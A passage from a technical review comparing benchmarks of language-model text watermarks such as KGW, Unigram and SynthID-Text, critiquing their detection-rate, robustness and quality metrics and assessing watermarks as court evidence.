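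*DMark* (2025) later adapted green-red watermarks to diffusion language models, which can fill in words out of order. There too, short texts needed strong settings, with a δ of at least 5 for reliable detection in texts under 50 tokens. A δ that large significantly degraded quality, as measured by perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model), while a δ of 2 or less kept quality intact and was sufficient for longer texts. This fits the objection to WaterBench, but it also suggests that the upper end of the MarkMyWords range may harm quality on some models or by some measures.

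Researchers can avoid choosing between the two methods by varying the strength of each watermark and plotting quality against detection, which Tu and colleagues conceded would be more accurate. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) does this with Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of coding tasks and one of school mathematics. Its new schemes outperformed earlier ones whether quality was measured by perplexity or by the share of correct answers. *MarkTune* plots similar curves for texts of 200 tokens. The tasks in *A Unified Framework* also call for long answers, so neither study's curves cover the two-word replies on which the two benchmarks disagree most.

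## MarkLLM and later tests: more schemes, more attacks and disputed metrics

Pan and colleagues built MarkLLM because every watermark came with its own code, so anyone comparing several had to get incompatible programs working first. MarkLLM provides nine schemes with the same few commands, which mark a text, run the detector or display the green and red tokens in colour. It also has twelve evaluation tools: two for detection rates, five that edit or paraphrase marked text, and five for text quality.

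Seven of the nine schemes belong to the KGW family. Besides KGW and Unigram, the family includes SWEET, which marks only high-entropy positions, and EWD, which marks text exactly as KGW does but gives high-entropy tokens more weight in detection. SIR and X-SIR tie the green list to meaning so that the mark survives rewording or translation. UPV trains a neural network as its detector, which lets outsiders check texts. The other two schemes are the exponential scheme and EXP-Edit, a variant designed to tolerate insertions and deletions.

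### The published test

For the main test, Pan and colleagues generated 200 watermarked texts with OPT-1.3B, the small model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had also used, and added 200 unmarked texts. The toolkit's example code limits each text to 200 new tokens. KGW and Unigram both ran at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2.

With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector caught 99.5% of KGW's texts and all of Unigram's. X-SIR had the lowest detection rate, at 93.5%. Almost any reasonable scheme passes a test like this, so it does little to distinguish them.

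Paraphrasing separates them more, but here the choice of metric can hide a good deal. Pan and colleagues give the true positive rate and an F1 score, which in this case combines the share of marked texts that the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. They don't give the false positive rate after paraphrasing. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, however, it follows from the other two:

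false positive rate = 2 × TPR / F1 − TPR − 1,

where TPR is the true positive rate. These are the results after GPT-3.5 had rewritten the marked texts:

| Scheme | True positive rate | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 84.5% | 0.858 | 12.5% |
| Unigram | 97.5% | 0.958 | 6% |
| SIR | 88.0% | 0.910 | 5.5% |
| EWD | 88.0% | 0.850 | 19% |
| Exponential | 72.0% | 0.776 | 13.5% |

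SIR and EWD look equally robust by true positive rate, but EWD wrongly flags more than three times as many unwatermarked texts as SIR. KGW's true positive rate of 84.5% also looks less impressive given its false positive rate of one in eight.

The false positives rise because Pan and colleagues chose a new threshold for each attack, the one that gave the best F1. For unedited KGW texts, the best threshold flagged only 0.5% of unmarked texts. Paraphrasing lowered the marked texts' scores, so the best threshold was also lower and flagged more unmarked texts. A real detector can't be adjusted this way, because its operator doesn't know which texts have been paraphrased. With the threshold fixed in advance at 1% false positives, KGW's detection rate after paraphrasing would have been lower than 84.5%, possibly much lower.

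### Which measure of quality?

Pan and colleagues measured quality in several ways. OPT-1.3B wrote the general texts, and two specialised models produced translations from German and computer programs.

| | Unmarked | KGW | Unigram | UPV | Exponential | EXP-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 8.2 | 13.6 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| Log diversity | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
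| Translation, BLEU | 31.8 | 28.2 | 26.1 | 28.3 | – | – |
| Programs that pass | 43% | 34% | 32% | 37% | 20% | 14% |
| Translation, GPT-4 win rate | – | 31% | 33% | 31% | – | – |

Log diversity is higher when a text repeats itself less. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation.

Perplexity is a flawed measure of quality because text that keeps repeating one phrase is easy to predict and so gets an excellent score. Piet and colleagues considered perplexity and dropped it for this reason. In the table, UPV has the best perplexity of the watermarking schemes but below-average diversity, while EXP-Edit has the worst perplexity and is more varied than the unmarked text. MarkLLM's example code prevents the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens. If the published test used that setting, it could not have shown the kind of loop that ruined many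 answers in WaterBench.

The baseline of 8.2 may be misleading too. Pan and colleagues' example script for perplexity uses human-written passages from the dataset (labelled "natural") as the unmarked texts. If the published figure came from the same script, the rise from 8.2 to 13.6 reflects both the watermark and the difference between human writing and that of a small 2022 model.

LLM judges avoid the problem with repetition, but they tend to prefer long answers and their own writing. Piet and colleagues tried to limit this by listing the grading criteria in the prompt and using different models to write and to judge. They also used MAUVE, which measures how far apart two collections of texts are, to compare marked and unmarked text, and the schemes ranked in much the same order as under the LLM judge. This agreement supports the ranking, but it is weaker support for the claim that readers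 would notice no difference.

Judges and reference scores can also disagree. Unigram has the lowest BLEU score in the table, yet it ties for the highest win rate when GPT-4 compares marked and unmarked translations. WaterBench had a similar conflict between ROUGE-L and GPT-4's preferences. But the translation win rates for all seven schemes tested are between 30% and 33%, so their order probably means nothing.

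Task scores such as the share of working programs come closest to what a user cares about, but they are noisy in small samples. With 100 programs per scheme, the difference between 43% and 34% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the two runs are independent. KGW's nine-point loss could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance, although MarkMyWords found a clear loss on a larger set of coding problems.

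### Why the exponential scheme did badly at code

The gap between KGW's 34% and the exponential scheme's 20% is harder to explain by chance, and it conflicts with the MarkMyWords results. In MarkMyWords, Llama 3 8B passed 11% of the programming tests with KGW and 11.5% with the exponential scheme, a difference within the margin of error of about 2 points.

The most likely explanation is a difference in decoding, the way the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. MarkLLM runs KGW inside a standard generation function, which by default draws only from the 50 most likely tokens. The exponential scheme uses its own sampling method instead, which at first could pick any token in the vocabulary. Pan and colleagues added a filter for unlikely tokens on 8 July 2024, about two months after the paper first appeared, according to their update log.

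Such tokens are rare but can ruin a program. If the tokens outside the top 50 have a combined probability of 0.5% at each position, a 100-token program has a 39% chance of containing at least one. The exponential scheme's high perplexity fits this explanation, since a watermark designed to preserve the model's probabilities should not raise perplexity much more than KGW does. In October 2024, Pan and colleagues added a version of the scheme with an adjustable sampling temperature, which also supports this explanation. Rerunning the code test with matched decoding would show whether it is correct.

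The exponential scheme still reduced passes by a third in MarkMyWords, which used the same decoding for both schemes. Piet and colleagues ran it with random numbers that depend on the three preceding tokens. Code often repeats short sequences, which repeats the random numbers too, so the choices are no longer independent. Only schemes with a long, fixed sequence of random numbers matched the unmarked model, and the most efficient of those left a detectable mark in only 28% of programs.

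### One setting per scheme

Piet and colleagues object that MarkLLM tests each watermark with a single configuration, whereas they searched hundreds of configurations for the best trade-offs. The objection is fair as far as rankings go. SIR passed 37% of the programs and KGW 34%, but SIR ran with a δ of 1 and KGW with a δ of 2, and the figures don't show what either scheme could do with a better setting.

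Pan and colleagues don't really dispute this. They present MarkLLM mainly as a toolkit, and say they used one configuration to demonstrate it and provide "preliminary reference data". They add that a proper comparison would need varied settings.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) supply some of that variation in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*. Their benchmark, UWBench, is mainly for unbiased schemes, but it includes KGW and Unigram at four values of δ. They measured quality on summaries and translations, and detection on open-ended texts of about 500 tokens from three small models. The detection rates below are for a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

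| Scheme and δ | Perplexity, summaries | BLEU, translations | Detected, unedited | Detected, 30% of tokens replaced | Detected, paraphrased by Dipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 6.4 | 20.2 | – | – | – |
| KGW, 0.5 | 6.5 | 20.6 | 43.9% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| KGW, 1 | 6.9 | 19.9 | 79.0% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
| KGW, 1.5 | 7.6 | 19.2 | 91.5% | 37.6% | 1.5% |
| KGW, 2 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 96.6% | 62.1% | 1.4% |
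| Unigram, 0.5 | 6.5 | 20.0 | 53.6% | 47.9% | 34.9% |
| Unigram, 1 | 6.9 | 20.1 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| Unigram, 1.5 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 44.5% |
| Unigram, 2 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 97.9% | 95.6% | 58.9% |

At δ = 1, KGW barely reduces translation quality, and the detector still catches about four in five long texts. Raising δ from 1.5 to 2 mainly makes the watermark more resistant to editing. It lowers BLEU by more than a point and raises the detection rate for unedited long texts by only five percentage points.

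KGW at δ = 2 loses 11% of its BLEU score both here and in MarkLLM, so that figure looks reliable. Its perplexity rises by 31% here but by 64% in MarkLLM, which adds to the doubts about MarkLLM's baseline. Unigram's BLEU score falls by 8% here but by 18% in MarkLLM. Unigram's green list is fixed, so a key that happens to make some common words red affects every sentence, and a test with one key may reflect the key more than the scheme.

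Unigram's detection rates also warrant some caution, because Wu and colleagues took their thresholds from theory. WaterBench found that theoretical thresholds can underestimate Unigram's false positives. Wu and colleagues also report the AUROC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one. With Unigram's detection rates at δ = 2, a detector that kept to its nominal false positive rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.987. The reported AUROC is 0.981, which suggests that the detector flagged more unmarked texts than its nominal rates allow.

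### Unbiased on average, but not for one key

Unbiased watermarks preserve the model's probabilities on average over keys, but a provider normally uses one key for a long time. Wu and colleagues prove that no detectable watermark can preserve the probabilities when a user repeatedly sends the same prompt under one key. For the detector to work, marked output must differ from unmarked output for some keys, and enough samples of the same prompt will reveal even a small difference.

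They measure this shift as follows:

1. Ten prompts each go to the marked model 1,000 times, always with the same key, and to the unmarked model 1,000 times.
2. For each prompt, they average a score such as BLEU over the 1,000 answers from each model.
3. They take the absolute difference between the two averages and then average these differences over the ten prompts.
4. They compare the result with the gap between two runs of the unmarked model, which differ only by chance.

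The absolute value matters because one key may improve the answers to one prompt and worsen those to another, and these effects would cancel out in an ordinary average.

In translation, two unmarked runs differed by 0.12 BLEU points. The gap was 2.0 for KGW at δ = 2 and 4.0 for Unigram, but also 2.5 for SynthID and 2.4 for EXP-Edit. Over 1,000 different prompts, SynthID had shown no loss, with a BLEU score of 20.4 against 20.2 for the unmarked model. A single answer from an unbiased scheme is therefore as good on average as an unmarked one, but someone who asks the same question many times may get answers that lean consistently in one direction, and for that user KGW's theoretical disadvantage largely disappears.

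### KGW against Unigram under attack

*Watermark under Fire* introduces WaterPark, the broadest test of robustness, with ten schemes and twelve kinds of attack in its main comparison. WaterPark fixes the false positive rate at 1% for every attack, which avoids MarkLLM's moving threshold. The next table gives detection rates for academic-paper conclusions written by Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the study's three models.

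| Change to the text | KGW | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Synonyms | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Misspellings | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Typos | 22.2% | 93.0% |
| Light paraphrasing by Dipper | 66.7% | 97.6% |
| Heavier paraphrasing by Dipper | 48.5% | 87.7% |
| Translation into French and back | 22.2% | 92.1% |
| One marked passage, 10% of the text | 0% | 85.7% |
| One marked passage, 25% of the text | 83.3% | 71.4% |

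Unigram holds up better against most changes, as its designers intended. *Watermark under Fire* presents this as a correction to Piet and colleagues, who it says consider Unigram fragile because its list is fixed. But none of the attacks in the table involves working out the green list, so they don't test Unigram's main weakness.

Some of WaterPark's numbers look noisy. Unigram's detector does better when 10% of a text carries the mark than when 25% does, which makes no sense as a real effect. Differences of 10 or 15 points between schemes may therefore mean little. WaterPark also runs each scheme at its default settings, so Piet and colleagues' complaint about MarkLLM applies to it too.

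After paraphrasing by the Dipper model, Unigram ranks above KGW in MarkLLM, WaterPark and UWBench, but KGW's detection rate was 88% in MarkLLM, 48.5% in this WaterPark test and about 1% in UWBench. The moving threshold inflates MarkLLM's figure, and the strength of the paraphrasing varied between the tests. The rate also depends on the model. Tamim and Khan (2026) point out in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that KGW's detection rate in WaterPark's results ranged from 85.8% with OPT-1.3B to 33.4% with a Llama 3 model under the same paraphrasing. MarkLLM's choice of OPT-1.3B therefore favoured KGW.

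Wu and colleagues consider paraphrasing too unstable for a benchmark and give more weight to random token replacement. In their tests, p-values varied about four times as much after paraphrasing with Dipper as after random replacement of 30% of tokens. Part of that difference arises because nearly all p-values are close to zero when a watermark survives an attack, so they can't vary much. They spread out when the attack destroys the mark in some texts but not in others. Random replacement gives steadier results, but people are more likely to paraphrase a text than to submit the nonsense that random replacement often produces.

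The schemes differ less under a stronger paraphraser. *Watermark under Fire* reports that after ChatGPT rewrote 100 detected texts per scheme, every scheme's detection rate fell below 30%.

### Watermarks as court evidence

Tamim and Khan used MarkLLM to examine whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. They tested KGW, Unigram and the toolkit's version of SynthID-Text against the Daubert standard, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Judges consider whether a method is testable, has been reviewed by experts, has a known error rate, has standards governing its use and is accepted in its field.

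Before any editing, the detectors caught only 9 of 30 marked texts with KGW, 5 with Unigram and 6 with SynthID-Text. After a small Qwen model paraphrased detected texts, the detectors caught none of the 100 KGW paraphrases, none of the 41 for Unigram and 1 of the 59 for SynthID-Text. Tamim and Khan conclude that all three methods pass only the first two parts of the standard and partly satisfy the last.

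Much of the high miss rate comes from the test's design, which used texts of only 50 tokens and a threshold of z = 4 for KGW and Unigram. With γ = 0.5, MarkLLM's default, a text must have at least 40 green tokens out of 50 to reach that threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' texts at δ = 2 averaged 80% green, or 40 in 50, so even their watermark would have missed about half of texts this short. A threshold of 34 green tokens would still keep false positives below 1% in theory.

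The paraphrasing results rest on little independent evidence because all 100 KGW paraphrases came from the same nine texts. These texts had probably barely passed the threshold, so a small loss of green tokens was enough to push them below it.

In court, a detector that misses 70% of marked texts can still provide strong evidence when it flags one, provided it almost never flags human writing. KGW and Unigram flagged none of 237 paraphrased human texts, but a sample of this size can't rule out a false positive rate of 1.6%, which is far too high for a criminal trial. SynthID-Text flagged 10 of 184, or 5.4%, including a standard sentence for typing practice. Tamim and Khan tested the open-source version in MarkLLM, so this rate may not apply to Google's own system.
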